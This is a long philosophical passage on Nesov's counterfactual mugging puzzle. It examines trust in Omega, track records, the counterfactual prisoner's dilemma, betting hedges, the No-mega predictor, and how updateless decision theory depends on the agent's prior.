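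The agent might also doubt her own estimate of the offer's expected utility. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has misjudged his true expected utilities, and they discuss how much this would help him plan for the next mugger. This advice is sensible when the calculation rests on a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

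These difficulties arise mainly when the promised reward is enormous. At Nesov's stakes, an agent needs a credence of 1% that the offer is genuine to justify paying, and ordinary suspicion of strangers keeps most people well below that.

### Stipulated trust and the possibility of insanity

Defenders of Nesov's puzzle can reply that it is not about how to identify an honest stranger. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Fixedness From Frailty* (2010) argued that what it would take to believe in Omega is irrelevant to problems about Omega. On this view, readers have to take what the characters know as given and consider what they should do next.

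This is a good answer to someone who refuses to discuss the puzzle, but less so to someone who wants to know whether to adopt the policy of paying in her own life. Another contributor to the same discussion noticed that counterfactual mugging differs from Newcomb's problem here. Newcomb's problem works equally well with a good guesser who has a consistent, better-than-even record. But an agent thinking about counterfactual mugging in advance is choosing what to do across everything that might happen to her, so it matters how likely she is to meet Omega.

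An agent has more reason to doubt the offer when the stakes are higher. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagined that Omega might have explained how to build a safe and beneficial superhuman AI if the coin had landed heads, and that on tails it asks the agent to murder 15 people. Someone who drew on Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions* rejected the example in a reply, arguing that the agent is more likely to have gone insane than to have received this offer from Omega.

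That comparison isn't enough to justify refusing by the payer's arithmetic. If the secret would have saved eight billion lives, the credence needed to justify killing 15 people is 15 in eight billion, or about 1 in 530 million. An agent could be almost certain that she had lost her mind and still calculate that she should kill them. This is Pascal's mugging again, except that the false claim may come from the agent's own mind. She has an especially good reason to distrust her estimates, because if her mind is damaged, it produced those too.

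Other commenters asked why the same doubt shouldn't apply when Omega wants only $100, since meeting Omega at all seems less likely than going insane. It probably should, but acting on a delusion does much less harm when it means losing $100 than when it means killing 15 real people.

A contributor to *Fixedness From Frailty* proposed ignoring any possibility in which one's decision makes no difference. If the agent is only imagining Omega, it doesn't matter how many boxes she takes, so she may as well choose as if Omega were real. This seems reasonable for Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help with the murders, because the victims might be real even if Omega is not. It also doesn't help with frauds, because an agent who pays a fraud loses real money.

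The agent could also test whether she is hallucinating. Meeting Omega is evidence both that Omega exists and that she is hallucinating, and hallucination remains more probable after the meeting because it was more probable before. But she can check other things that would differ between the two cases, such as whether her friends see Omega too and whether the world stays consistent for years afterwards. Enough varied tests could in principle make Omega the better explanation. One contributor recalled that many naturalists first took the platypus for a hoax and changed their minds after further evidence.

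The people who most need to test their sanity may not think to do it. A contributor described a woman withdrawing from steroids who hallucinated that secret agencies were setting up a communications centre in her hospital room. It never occurred to her to check whether this was plausible. Another contributor therefore suggested committing in advance to test one's sanity whenever something sufficiently unlikely happens.

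To address the worry about insanity, Yudkowsky suggested imagining a world where Omega is known to exist and has long kept promises of this kind, so that nobody regards belief in Omega as a sign of madness. When he pictured himself among many other people facing similar dilemmas, he felt much less uncomfortable, even about the versions with higher stakes. He concluded that some of his reluctance came from a social constraint, though he had taken it for a purely ethical one.

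### Track records and testimony

In the world Yudkowsky describes, the agent doesn't have to rely on Omega's word, because she can ask other people what happened to them. A payer whose coin landed heads will have received $10,000. A fraud who wanted the same reputation would have to pay out about half the time, losing an average of $4,950 per payer, so few frauds could afford it. If ten payers have met the same asker and all ten report tails, the agent should be suspicious, since the chance of that happening with a genuine Omega is only 1 in 1,024.

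The witnesses have to be trustworthy, because a fraud can hire people to say they won. The agent also has to know that her visitor is the Omega they met and not an impostor.

Even an accurate record of payments doesn't fully establish that Omega can predict. Every round of Newcomb's problem reveals both the prediction and the choice, so observers can count the mistakes, but no round of counterfactual mugging reveals both. If the coin lands heads, observers can tell what Omega predicted from whether it pays, but they never see what the person would have done if asked. If it lands tails, they see what the person does but not what Omega would have predicted. Suppose 60% of people hand over the $100 when asked. A rich eccentric who paid a random 60% of people when the coin landed heads would leave the same record as a perfect predictor, but being willing to hand over the $100 would not improve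 anyone's chance of being paid by him.

Omega could close this gap by sealing a written prediction before each visit and letting witnesses open it after the person has answered. It could also rely on a reputation earned in other games. One commenter under Nesov's post proposed that, instead of stipulating Omega's honesty, the problem should give the agent memories of a billion rounds of Newcomb's problem. Another objected that a person takes only about ten million breaths a year, so someone who remembered a billion rounds should suspect that she was a simulation with altered memories. That objection is sensible if the agent must become nearly certain from personal experience, but an agent who needs a credence of only 1% can rely on far fewer rounds, most of them played by other people.

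People who present Newcomb's problem often add a backstory, for example that society has documented Omega's predictions for years without finding a mistake. Demski treats this backstory as significant in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, though he writes that from one perspective it is irrelevant fluff that merely helps a reluctant listener imagine the case. His reason is that a realistic agent isn't born with the correct probabilities for the problem it is about to face. It has to have lived for some time and gathered enough evidence to be confident that it faces this problem.

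Demski adds that people who apply UDT to a puzzle usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the description. In counterfactual mugging, the description doesn't state those probabilities directly. Omega reports that the coin landed tails, and the reader infers a prior on which heads was equally likely and Omega would have paid. If Omega has a documented history, the agent has grounds for such a prior. Without that history, the reader has supplied the 50% chance of $10,000 on her behalf.

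A public record creates a difficulty for Nesov's story. If Omega were credible because it was famous for playing this game, the agent would probably have heard of the game before the toss, and could have signed a contract or at least made up her mind. But Nesov says only that the agent didn't know about the game. She might have known for years that Omega was honest and a superb judge of people, and still be hearing about the coin for the first time. An agent who had heard nothing about Omega would have to rely on what she could find out after the request, perhaps by phoning someone she already trusts.

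## Which agent does better? Variants that test both sides

Payers and refusers disagree about what the agent should do even when she has good evidence about Omega and believes everything it says. Each side claims that its agents do better.

Suppose Omega visits 100 payers and 100 refusers, and the coin lands heads for half of each group. Fifty payers receive $10,000 each and fifty lose $100 each, so the payers gain $495,000 in total. The refusers gain nothing. But among those who saw tails, each refuser is $100 better off than each payer.

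Nesov ended *Counterfactual Mugging* by asking whether giving up the $100 is "an example of winning". The slogan that rational agents should win supports paying if one counts everyone Omega visits. Leong argued that it supports refusing if one counts only the people who saw tails. The refuser thinks only those people are relevant, because the agent knows she saw tails.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that appeals to winning give little guidance in choosing a decision theory, because people disagree about what it means to do systematically better under uncertainty. One commenter on the paper went further and claimed that anyone who defines winning precisely has already chosen a decision theory.

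### Testing acts and testing decision theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, develops a more careful version of the appeal to success. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing medicines. The decision theorist runs thought experiments, whose results follow from the description of the problem, and a theory succeeds if it produces the best average payout.

An experimenter studying Newcomb's problem has to decide what to vary. She could vary the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed, and would find that taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. Or she could vary the decision theory the agent uses and let the prediction respond to it. Agents whose theory recommends one box would then usually get a million dollars. Greene thinks that, for someone interested in causes, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which of these experiments to run.

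Greene favours testing theories by how well their followers do, because it would be odd if being rational held people back. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can keep someone from her goals, but if two people are equal in these respects, the one who tends to do better seems to be the more rational. Two-boxers can't complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever her reasons. But Greene excludes cases in which the reward depends on which theory the agent follows. If a demon killed followers of CDT, their deaths would not be evidence against CDT, just as a drug trial is worthless if someone poisons the patients who take the drug.

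Greene doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but Omega's offer isn't unfair in this way, since Omega rewards anyone who would hand over the $100, whatever their reason. An experiment comparing acts would begin when Omega asks for the money, so the coin would show tails in every trial and refusing would be better by $100. An experiment comparing theories would begin earlier, when the agent could still adopt a theory, so the coin would land heads in half the trials and payers would gain $4,950 on average.

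A refuser can question the design of the second experiment. Greene builds each experiment from the agent's own beliefs, assuming they match the real chances. When Nesov's agent decides, she is certain that the coin landed tails. If the experiment includes that certainty, the coin lands tails in every trial, and payers lose $100 each even though the experiment compares theories. The payer can answer that tails was bad luck and that a fair comparison should remove luck, but the refuser knows the coin landed tails and sees no reason to ignore it.

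Earlier theories with the same motivation give different answers. Gauthier proposed in 1986 that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Greene points out that Gauthier didn't specify the time, and the best plan includes paying Omega only if it is chosen before the toss. The philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to plans she has made, so Nesov's agent, who never planned for Omega, would refuse to pay. Greene considers this a weakness, since such an agent does badly whenever nobody warns her that a predictor is coming.

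Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids that weakness by using hypothetical commitments, but Greene finds a different problem in it. If choosing a strategy can causally affect only later predictions, the best strategy depends on whether the prediction has already been made, and it is hard to say what probability an agent with no evidence should assign to that.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells offers followers of CDT another reply to arguments from success. He distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In the mugging, payers and refusers who see tails have the same options, and the refusers leave with more money. On heads, nobody has a decision to make. A payer will answer that her way of deciding earned her the $10,000 on heads, so the dispute is again about whether to test acts or theories. Wells doesn't reject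 every argument from success, and he makes one against EDT using a different problem.

### A mugging on both sides of the coin

The argument for paying would be stronger if it included a problem in which payers do better than refusers however the coin lands. According to LessWrong's entry, Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it independently suggested such a problem, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. This is the symmetric version that satisfied Leong after his 2019 challenge.

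Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. This variant combines two counterfactual muggings, since paying on either result earns the reward on the other.

| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
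| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent who always pays finishes $9,900 ahead of one who never pays, whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it no longer matters whether one averages over the two outcomes.

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two identical programs played. Here the two players are the same agent on heads and on tails. After tails, a follower of CDT reasons that handing over $100 now has no effect on what she would have done on heads. Refusing leaves her with $10,000 instead of $9,900 if she would have paid on heads, and with $0 instead of −$100 if she would have refused. So she refuses, and because she would reason the same way on heads, she always leaves with nothing.

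Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. He thought it would be unprincipled to evaluate acts in general but make an exception for cases like this one. He also thought that once an agent has adopted the updateless view, it is natural to pay in Nesov's original problem too, because the coin is fair.

An agent who evaluates policies can still refuse to pay. If she has seen tails and looks for the policy with the best outcome on tails, she will choose "pay only on heads" and so refuse. If she has seen heads, she will choose "pay only on tails" and also refuse. To get the $9,900, she has to rank policies by their expected value under the prior, or recognise that her two choices are likely to match.

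The second possibility is the basis of the main objection to Leong's argument. A follower of EDT who has seen tails can treat paying as evidence that she would also have paid on heads, and therefore that Omega will give her $10,000. If paying raises the probability that she would have paid on heads by an amount d, it is the better choice when

d × $10,000 > $100,

that is, when d is more than one percentage point. For someone who reasons in the same way on both sides, d should be close to 100 points. One of Leong's critics compared the situation to a dilemma between twins in rooms with differently coloured walls. The colours distinguish the twins but give neither of them a reason to choose differently.

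This agent pays to enrich her actual self and gives heads no weight. She therefore gets $9,900 in the symmetric problem and keeps her $100 in the original. Because she follows the same rule in both, Leong's charge of an unprincipled fudge doesn't apply to her.

Leong granted that the symmetric problem doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original. He was arguing against a principle often used to justify refusing, that an agent should compare only possibilities consistent with what she already knows. But an agent who follows EDT obeys this principle and still gets $9,900. Leong acknowledged that he also had to assume the agent's choices on the two sides are independent.

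Leong then suggested making the sides unequal, with Omega asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Someone who always pays would get $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. Since an agent willing to pay $100 might not pay $200, he suspected that it would now have to think about whole policies. The change seems too small to have this effect. After tails, a follower of EDT will pay if d is even slightly more than two percentage points, and anyone who would give up $200 for a chance at $10,000 would almost certainly give up $100.

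Changing the order of events would be more effective. Suppose that before asking for money, Omega announces what the agent would have done on the other side. She gets the $10,000 only if she would have paid there, whatever she does now. Paying is no longer evidence that she will get the $10,000, so a follower of EDT refuses. She does the same on the other side and always ends with $0, while an agent who pays regardless of the announcement always ends with $9,900.

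In this version, followers of both CDT and EDT do worse in the actual branch than a payer does. That is a disadvantage of refusing, but they already face a similar one in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and if they can accept it there, they can accept it here. A policy of paying also leaves the agent richer in the symmetric problem whichever way the coin lands, but $100 poorer after tails in Nesov's problem. Leong's example shows that an agent can harm her actual self by ignoring the other branch, but not that she should accept a loss to her actual self for a gain in the other branch.

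### Betting on the coin beforehand

Another argument from the same discussion tries to put payers ahead on both sides of the original mugging. Suppose that before Omega tosses the coin, anyone may bet on it at even odds. A refuser who doesn't bet ends with $0. A payer can bet $5,050 on tails, with these results:

heads: $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950;

tails: $5,050 − $100 = $4,950.

The refuser can't catch up by betting on the coin at even odds. If she bets X dollars on heads, she finishes with X on heads and −X on tails. The payer can copy that bet and add a $5,050 bet on tails, finishing with $4,950 + X on heads and $4,950 − X on tails. She is then $4,950 ahead of the refuser either way. Even-odds bets on a fair coin don't change either agent's average, which is $4,950 for the payer and $0 for the refuser, so the refuser can't finish ahead on both heads and tails.

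The bet moves money from heads to tails, so the payer gets $4,950 for certain instead of an average of $4,950. This seems to answer a refuser who claims to care only about the actual branch, because the payer is richer than the refuser whichever branch is actual.

Leong objected that Nesov's agent can't place such a bet, because she first hears of the game after the toss. If she had known about it earlier, she could have signed a contract to pay.

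If the agent had made the right bet by accident, that wouldn't strengthen the case for paying. Suppose she had put $5,050 on tails. When Omega asks for the $100, she has already won the bet, so she finishes with $4,950 if she pays and $5,050 if she refuses. The guaranteed advantage comes from a plan to bet and then pay, but by the time Omega asks, only the payment is left to decide.

The bet raises a harder question for a refuser who knows the game in advance but can't bind herself to pay. She could secure $4,950 by betting and then paying, but after winning the bet she would prefer to keep the $100. Omega foresees this, so on heads it would give her nothing and she would lose her $5,050. Since she can't rely on herself to pay, she has no reason to make the bet as a hedge, and she misses the certain $4,950.

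Most people would think something has gone wrong here. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni treat it as common ground that it is bad to choose a series of actions you are certain is worse than some alternative. But they also describe Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", which treats a person at different times as different decision-makers. The later self then arguably has no obligation to spare the earlier self a sure loss, although the earlier self should bind the later one if she can. A refuser who accepts Hedden's view can defend each of her choices, but she has to treat her future self as someone who may not cooperate with her.

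### A reward of $101

An agent might care about the other branch without caring about it as much as her own. One LessWrong commenter, who found full updatelessness problematic, considered this middle position and proposed a way to test it. Omega still asks for $100 on tails, but promises only $101 on heads. The policy of paying is then worth

0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50,

so an updateless agent pays. An agent that cared noticeably less about the other world, or about its own counterpart there, would refuse.

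Suppose an agent that has seen tails values a dollar on heads k times as much as a dollar on tails. It pays when k times the promised reward is more than $100. An updateless agent has a k of 1 and pays for any reward above $100, while an updateful agent has a k of 0 and never pays. With Nesov's $10,000 reward, any k above 0.01 is enough, so an agent that hardly cares about heads makes the same choice as one that cares about it fully. With a $101 reward, k has to exceed about 0.99.

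Setting k to one half as a compromise brings back the refuser's difficulties on a smaller scale. If Omega promises $150, this agent refuses, although before the toss it would have valued the policy of paying at $25 and signed a contract to pay. In a counterfactual prisoner's dilemma with a reward of $101, always paying gains $1 whichever way the coin lands. If the agent treats its two choices as independent, it refuses in both cases and gets nothing.

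The commenter also considered splitting the agent's values into an updateless part concerned with other people and a self-interested part that changes with what the agent observes. Such an agent might give Omega $100 from a charity's account because the charity would have received $101 on heads, but refuse to give $100 of its own even though it would have received $10,000 on heads. This split might appeal to someone who finds it strange to pay for her own benefit once she knows she won't receive any. It still conflicts with her earlier judgement, since before the toss her self-interested part would also have wanted her to pay.

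The $101 version is a poor test of what people think about updating, because the prize is only $1 more than the payment. Even an updateless agent should refuse if Omega predicts correctly less than about 99.5% of the time, or if the agent, on hearing the request, is less than 99% sure that the offer is genuine. Someone who would pay for $10,000 but not for $101 may give the heads branch full weight and just have a small doubt about Omega.

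### Lives instead of money

In other variants, Omega demands something worse than the loss of $100. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* replaced the $100 with 15 murders and the reward with safe superhuman AI. One reader replied that, assuming Omega was trustworthy, he would "of course" murder 15 people. Most people would find this much harder to accept than handing over $100, even if they set aside the worry that the agent has gone insane.

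By the payer's reasoning, with a fair coin and a perfect predictor, agreeing is the better policy whenever the benefit on heads is greater than the harm on tails, whatever Omega asks for. Someone who pays $100 for this reason therefore needs to explain why she would refuse to kill someone when the benefit on heads outweighs that harm.

She may refuse because she thinks killing innocent people is wrong whatever the benefits. UDT doesn't tell an agent what to value, so an updateless agent could think no reward justifies killing and decide before the toss to refuse. A follower of CDT might kill 15 people if doing so would cause enough good. So refusing to commit the murders isn't a sign that someone rejects updateless reasoning.

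Another explanation is that the murder victims haven't necessarily accepted a gamble like the one in Nesov's version, where the person who loses $100 on tails would have won $10,000 on heads. If Omega would choose the victims at random from everyone alive, each person faces a tiny risk of being killed and has an even chance of living in a world with safe AI, so perhaps everyone would agree in advance. If Omega had named the 15 before the toss, each of them would have faced a 50% chance of being murdered and could reasonably have rejected a deal that suited everybody else.

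These replies work only if the payoffs leave something out. If the payoffs already include the wrong of killing and the claims of the victims, and the benefit on heads is still larger, a consistent payer has to agree.

Another commenter raised the stakes as far as they would go. On tails, Omega asks the agent to blow up our Hubble volume, which is roughly the observable universe. On heads, it would have filled ten such volumes with whatever humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. If each of the ten would have been at least as valuable as our own, the policy of agreeing is worth at least

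0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 universes.

The commenter called this a "transparently excellent deal" but admitted it was morbid. The refuser can say the deal shows what is wrong with paying $100, because the agent would be destroying something real for the sake of something she knows will never exist.

But even before the toss, many people would refuse a 50% chance of destroying the observable universe in exchange for an equal chance of ten better ones. If so, their reluctance after tails comes from how they value such outcomes, and refusing would be consistent with their original policy. To learn whether someone objects to updateless reasoning itself, one would have to find a loss she would have agreed to risk before the toss and ask whether she would still accept it after seeing tails.

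## Predictors with the opposite reward, and the prior a policy needs

The payer calculates on the assumption that the agent's willingness to hand over $100 matters in only two situations, one where Omega's coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. In a comment under Nesov's 2009 post, the LessWrong user Caspian described a third. The agent meets No-mega, a being as trustworthy and perceptive as Omega but with the opposite reward. Without tossing a coin or offering her a choice, No-mega describes counterfactual mugging to her and predicts what she would have done if Omega had asked her for $100. It gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid.

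Caspian then imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and plays its usual game. Caspian asked what the agent should precommit to before opening the box.

### How likely the opposite predictor has to be

Suppose the agent's prior gives probability g to meeting a genuine Omega and probability n to meeting No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950g, since No-mega gives payers nothing. A policy of refusing is worth $10,000n. Paying is the better policy when

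$4,950g > $10,000n,

that is, when n is below 0.495g. No-mega needs to be only about half as likely as Omega to tip the balance, because it rewards refusers every time, while Omega rewards payers only on heads.

In Caspian's box the two probabilities add up to 1, so paying is better when p is below 0.495 ÷ 1.495, or about 33%. A commenter in the thread put the threshold at 9/29, or about 31%. The commenter worked in thousands of dollars but entered the $100 loss as 1 instead of 0.1, making it a $1,000 loss.

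Whether paying or refusing is the better policy depends on the ratio of the two beings' probabilities, however small both are. If the agent gave Omega one chance in a trillion before meeting it, refusing is better once No-mega's probability exceeds about one in two trillion.

Testing an asker's honesty protects a payer from most frauds, but it doesn't help here either, because No-mega isn't pretending to be Omega. No-mega rewards people who would refuse to pay even an Omega that had passed every test, so someone who pays only after such tests still doesn't get No-mega's $10,000.

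A 2020 LessWrong post uses this point to argue that an agent can follow UDT and keep her $100. The post gives Omega and No-mega equal probability. Its author had changed their mind about the puzzle many times, and kept feeling that giving Omega money for no real gain was not winning.

| Situation | Prior probability | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
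| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

When Omega appears, the agent learns that she is not in the third row, which may make paying look attractive again, although by then she also knows that she is not in the first row.

The same argument also tells people to refuse in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma if they are equally likely to meet Omega or No-mega. In that problem, Omega asks for $100 on both sides of the coin, and someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. Always paying is worth half of $9,900, or $4,950, while refusing is worth half of No-mega's $10,000, or $5,000. An updateless agent with this prior who meets Omega therefore refuses and gets nothing, when paying would have made her $9,900 richer however the coin landed. A follower of EDT who knows that she has met Omega still pays and gets the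 $9,900. Whether the updateless agent gives the more attractive answer in this problem therefore depends on what else is in her prior.

### May meeting Omega count as evidence?

The forum post *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Omega can convince the agent that it is genuine only after she has met it. If she may change her probabilities because of the meeting, it is unclear why she should not also change them because the coin landed tails, and once she does, paying only loses her $100. If she may not, she has to follow the policy that was best by her original prior, from before she had heard of Omega or learned anything else about the world, and that prior may favour refusing.

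The second option requires the original prior to include both beings. Demski and Garrabrant note that doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to works fine if the prior already contains every possibility. We will assume for now that it does.

An updateless agent still uses what she observes, as a commenter on the 2020 post illustrated with a simple case. The agent faces a red button and a green button. Her prior gives a 75% chance that a sign will offer $5 for pressing red and a 25% chance that it will offer $5 for pressing green. When she sees the offer for green, she presses green. She still gives three times as much weight to the worlds where the sign offers $5 for red, but what she does on seeing the green offer makes no difference in those worlds.

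The commenter thought that meeting Omega should work in the same way, because the agent's choice would then have a large and predictable effect on what Omega does and none on worlds where No-mega exists instead. The 2020 post's author correctly replied that the choice does affect those worlds, since No-mega pays according to how the agent would treat Omega. Meeting Omega lets an updateless agent disregard the worlds where her response to its request changes nothing, which are nearly all worlds. But she can't disregard No-mega, for the same reason that she can't disregard heads after seeing tails.

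Anyone who wants to pay on updateless grounds therefore still faces this dilemma. Some defenders of paying have tried to escape it by keeping No-mega out of the problem, and others by arguing that No-mega carries too little weight to matter.

### Excluding No-mega by stipulation

One reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* is that the problem excludes No-mega. On this view, Omega is made trustworthy only so that the agent will believe in the situation as described and can ignore all others. Thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, so if No-mega turned out to be likelier than Omega under some reasonable prior, the right response would be to change the thought experiment.

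This is a fair way to isolate the question of whether an agent should give weight to heads after seeing tails, but the stipulation has to say more than Nesov's does, as an earlier exchange on LessWrong showed. In one scenario, Omega proves to the agent that No-mega doesn't exist and then asks for $100. In a second, No-mega proves to her that Omega doesn't exist and then rewards her if she would have refused to pay in the first. If Omega's proof would persuade her to pay, she gets nothing in the second scenario.

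A defender of paying answered that Omega would have to prove the stronger claim that No-mega *could not* exist, meaning that hardly any of the possible worlds in the agent's prior contain it. The critic replied that Omega would then be proving that her prior had favoured Omega over No-mega all along, and called this "a very tall order". The problem has to stipulate something about the agent's prior, because nothing Omega tells her can change that prior, even if Omega is honest about the coin, the reward and its own existence.

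The same critic reported that Nesov, when pressed, admitted he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life. Intending to pay is better than intending to refuse if Omega turns up but worse if No-mega does, and nobody knows which is more common. Nesov can be unsure about real life and still think that "pay" is the right answer to the puzzle as stated.

A commenter on the 2020 post argued that leaving No-mega out is ordinary scientific practice. Models of an experiment don't include the chance that a refrigerator will fall from the sky onto the apparatus. For an updateless agent, a closer equivalent is a funding agency that the experimenters know won't fund an experiment whose results might be politically unwelcome. Either could happen, and it is reasonable to leave both out of the model. The comparison seems right, but the experimenter can look up and see that no refrigerator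 is falling. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega by observing that it is absent from her own world, because that absence doesn't reduce its weight in her decision.

### Does No-mega undo every thought experiment?

Nesov objected that the 2020 post's argument could be used to support any conclusion. If we can add No-mega to the mugging, we can also add a being that gives $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards people for defecting, or for cooperating, in a prisoner's dilemma. An earlier commenter had made the point more playfully by adding MetaOmega, which pays only those to whom No-mega would have given nothing, and O-mega, which kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist".

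O-mega is easy to exclude on other grounds because it punishes people for the theory they hold, and Greene excludes such cases from his comparisons. No-mega is harder to exclude this way because, like Omega, it considers only what people would do, not why.

The rest of the objection holds for updateless agents but not for everyone. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and a second being gives $1 million to anyone who would take both boxes in that problem. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. So an updateless agent will take both boxes if her prior probability of meeting the second being is more than 0.979 times that of meeting the Newcomb predictor. A follower of EDT who is standing in front of the boxes knows she hasn't met the second being, so she can ignore it and still takes one box.

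No-mega and similar predictors therefore affect the choice in Newcomb's problem only for agents who don't update. Someone who wants to take one box doesn't have to be such an agent, because EDT also supports taking one box. Someone who wants to pay Omega can't rely on CDT or EDT, because both imply refusing after tails. The objection shows that updateless reasoning needs an assumption about the prior in every problem, but not that the assumption is true.

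The 2020 post gave a different answer. It argued that committing to pay Omega, before having any reason to think that Omega exists, is a bet on one particular god. In most problems, a sensible person ignores what some random god might reward, because worrying about it is like accepting Pascal's wager. By the same standard, a sensible person would ignore Omega too. This argument seems persuasive for an agent who hasn't yet met Omega. Nesov responded that ignoring both Omega and the random god doesn't make refusal the default, because an agent who maximises expected utility picks the policy with the higher estimate and has no special preference for leaving things as they are.

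### Whether strange predictors cancel out

If the agent must consider No-mega, perhaps she should also consider Yes-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who *would* pay Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose her prior gives it probability y. Paying is then the better policy when

$4,950g + $10,000y > $10,000n,

or when n − y is below 0.495g. If she has no reason to expect one of these beings more than the other, n and y are equal and the decision depends on Omega alone.

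A participant in the earlier LessWrong exchange tried to turn this into a general argument. Any being that does one thing if the agent would pay Omega and another if she would refuse has a counterpart that does the reverse. She has no evidence that either is more likely, so the effects of all such pairs add up to zero. Omega also has a counterpart, which makes the same speech but secretly rewards refusers. That counterpart would be lying, and Omega is honest by hypothesis, so the participant thought that the counterpart's prior probability was negligible and that Omega was the only being the agent still had to consider.

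A critic pointed out that if the agent can tell honest beings from dishonest ones and adjusts their probabilities to match, some honest beings will have dishonest counterparts, and the pairs will no longer balance. The participant responded by redefining a counterpart, and the critic complained that the definition was becoming increasingly complicated. The participant also admitted being somewhat uneasy that tiny probabilities might decide the matter if the symmetry were not exact, especially when the stakes were high.

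That unease is justified. If strange beings that reward refusers are together 1,000 times as likely as Omega, paying remains the better policy only if beings that reward payers are at most about 0.05% less likely than that. The imbalance could just as easily favour paying, but then the agent would be paying because of the other beings, and Omega's offer would hardly matter.

It is also unclear why Omega should not cancel out too. Before the meeting, Omega and its lying counterpart are two strange beings among many. The agent can treat the liar as negligible once she knows that Omega is honest, but she knows this only because of the meeting, and the dilemma was about whether she may take the meeting into account. Nesov saw this problem. He thought that unspecified predictors almost certainly cancel out, so including them does little harm, but that it is difficult to justify keeping Omega in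 the calculation while discarding the rest.

### Setting aside only the coin

Nesov's own solution is to choose what the agent forgets. In his story she never knows the rules of the game without also knowing how the coin landed, but we can construct that state of knowledge and ask which policy would be best from there. In that state she gives heads a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. She still knows that she is dealing with the genuine Omega, so No-mega gets no weight.

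He then asked why she should set aside the coin's result but not her knowledge of the game, and answered "No reason", since UDT aims to set aside everything and commit to a response for all eventualities. But setting aside only the coin gives her a problem she can solve, and he thought an agent who noticed this would commit to paying. By the same reasoning, she should refuse if she knows a being like No-mega is at work.

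Another commenter on the 2020 post reached a similar position with a different argument. The agent has met Omega but not No-mega. She could follow a broad policy of cooperating with beings she has good reason to think exist, in her own universe or one close to it. Once she learns of Omega, she should act as though she had been committed to cooperating with it all along.

Both proposals tell her to pay, and both match how most people read the puzzle, but neither gives a reason for treating the two pieces of knowledge differently. A standpoint isn't right just because it makes a problem easier to solve. The usual reason for ignoring the coin's result is that the agent would have wanted to commit herself before the toss, and that reason also applies to the earlier time when she knew of neither being. If she thought them equally likely then, she would have signed a contract to refuse, because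 refusing had an expected value of $5,000 and paying only $2,475. A payer who appeals to the contract before the toss has to explain why this earlier one doesn't count.

She might say that everyone can agree on the odds of a fair coin but nobody knows the odds of Omega against No-mega, so the earlier contract rests on a number the agent made up. This point has some merit, but it is a reason to distrust the earlier calculation, and she still has to argue that an agent with a distrusted prior should pay.

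### The extra complexity of No-mega

The remaining defence is that the agent's original prior, which determines its policy, favours Omega. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one participant said that an agent in the real world presumably has a broad prior, such as the one used in Solomonoff induction, and would pay because muggers are likelier than anti-muggers under that prior. The original poster accepted this, but was surprised that so many people say an updateless agent pays without mentioning this condition.

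A description of No-mega has to include Omega's game, because No-mega rewards people for how they would act in it. No-mega therefore seems to take more bits to describe than Omega, and under Solomonoff's prior each extra bit roughly halves its probability. One objection, from the 2020 post, is that No-mega might predict the agent's response without simulating a meeting with Omega, as one can often tell what a program will output without running it. That is true, but a description of No-mega must still say what it is predicting, however it makes the prediction.

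Let b be the number of extra bits, so that n is g divided by 2 to the power of b. Paying is better when

2^b > $10,000 ÷ $4,950 ≈ 2.02.

One extra bit is not quite enough, because refusing is then worth $5,000g and paying is worth $4,950g, but two bits are enough. The commenter who proposed this defence used 100 bits as an example and thought the true figure was probably several hundred, which would make No-mega's weight negligible.

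But No-mega might be more generous. Each time its reward doubles, the payer needs one more bit.

| No-mega's reward to refusers | Extra bits needed for paying to be better |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 |
| $1 million | 8 |
| $1 billion | 18 |
| $1 trillion | 28 |

To overcome 100 extra bits, No-mega would have to offer more than about $6 billion trillion trillion. A sum that large takes few bits to specify, because "ten to the power of 34" is a short phrase. Rewards can therefore grow much faster than the length of their descriptions, as in Pascal's mugging. The payer can block this by putting a ceiling on her utility. If nothing could be worth more to her than $1 trillion, 28 extra bits are enough to protect her from any No-mega. Without a ceiling, she can argue that a Yes-mega offering the same sum to payers needs about as many bits, but then she is again relying on the two offers to cancel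 out.

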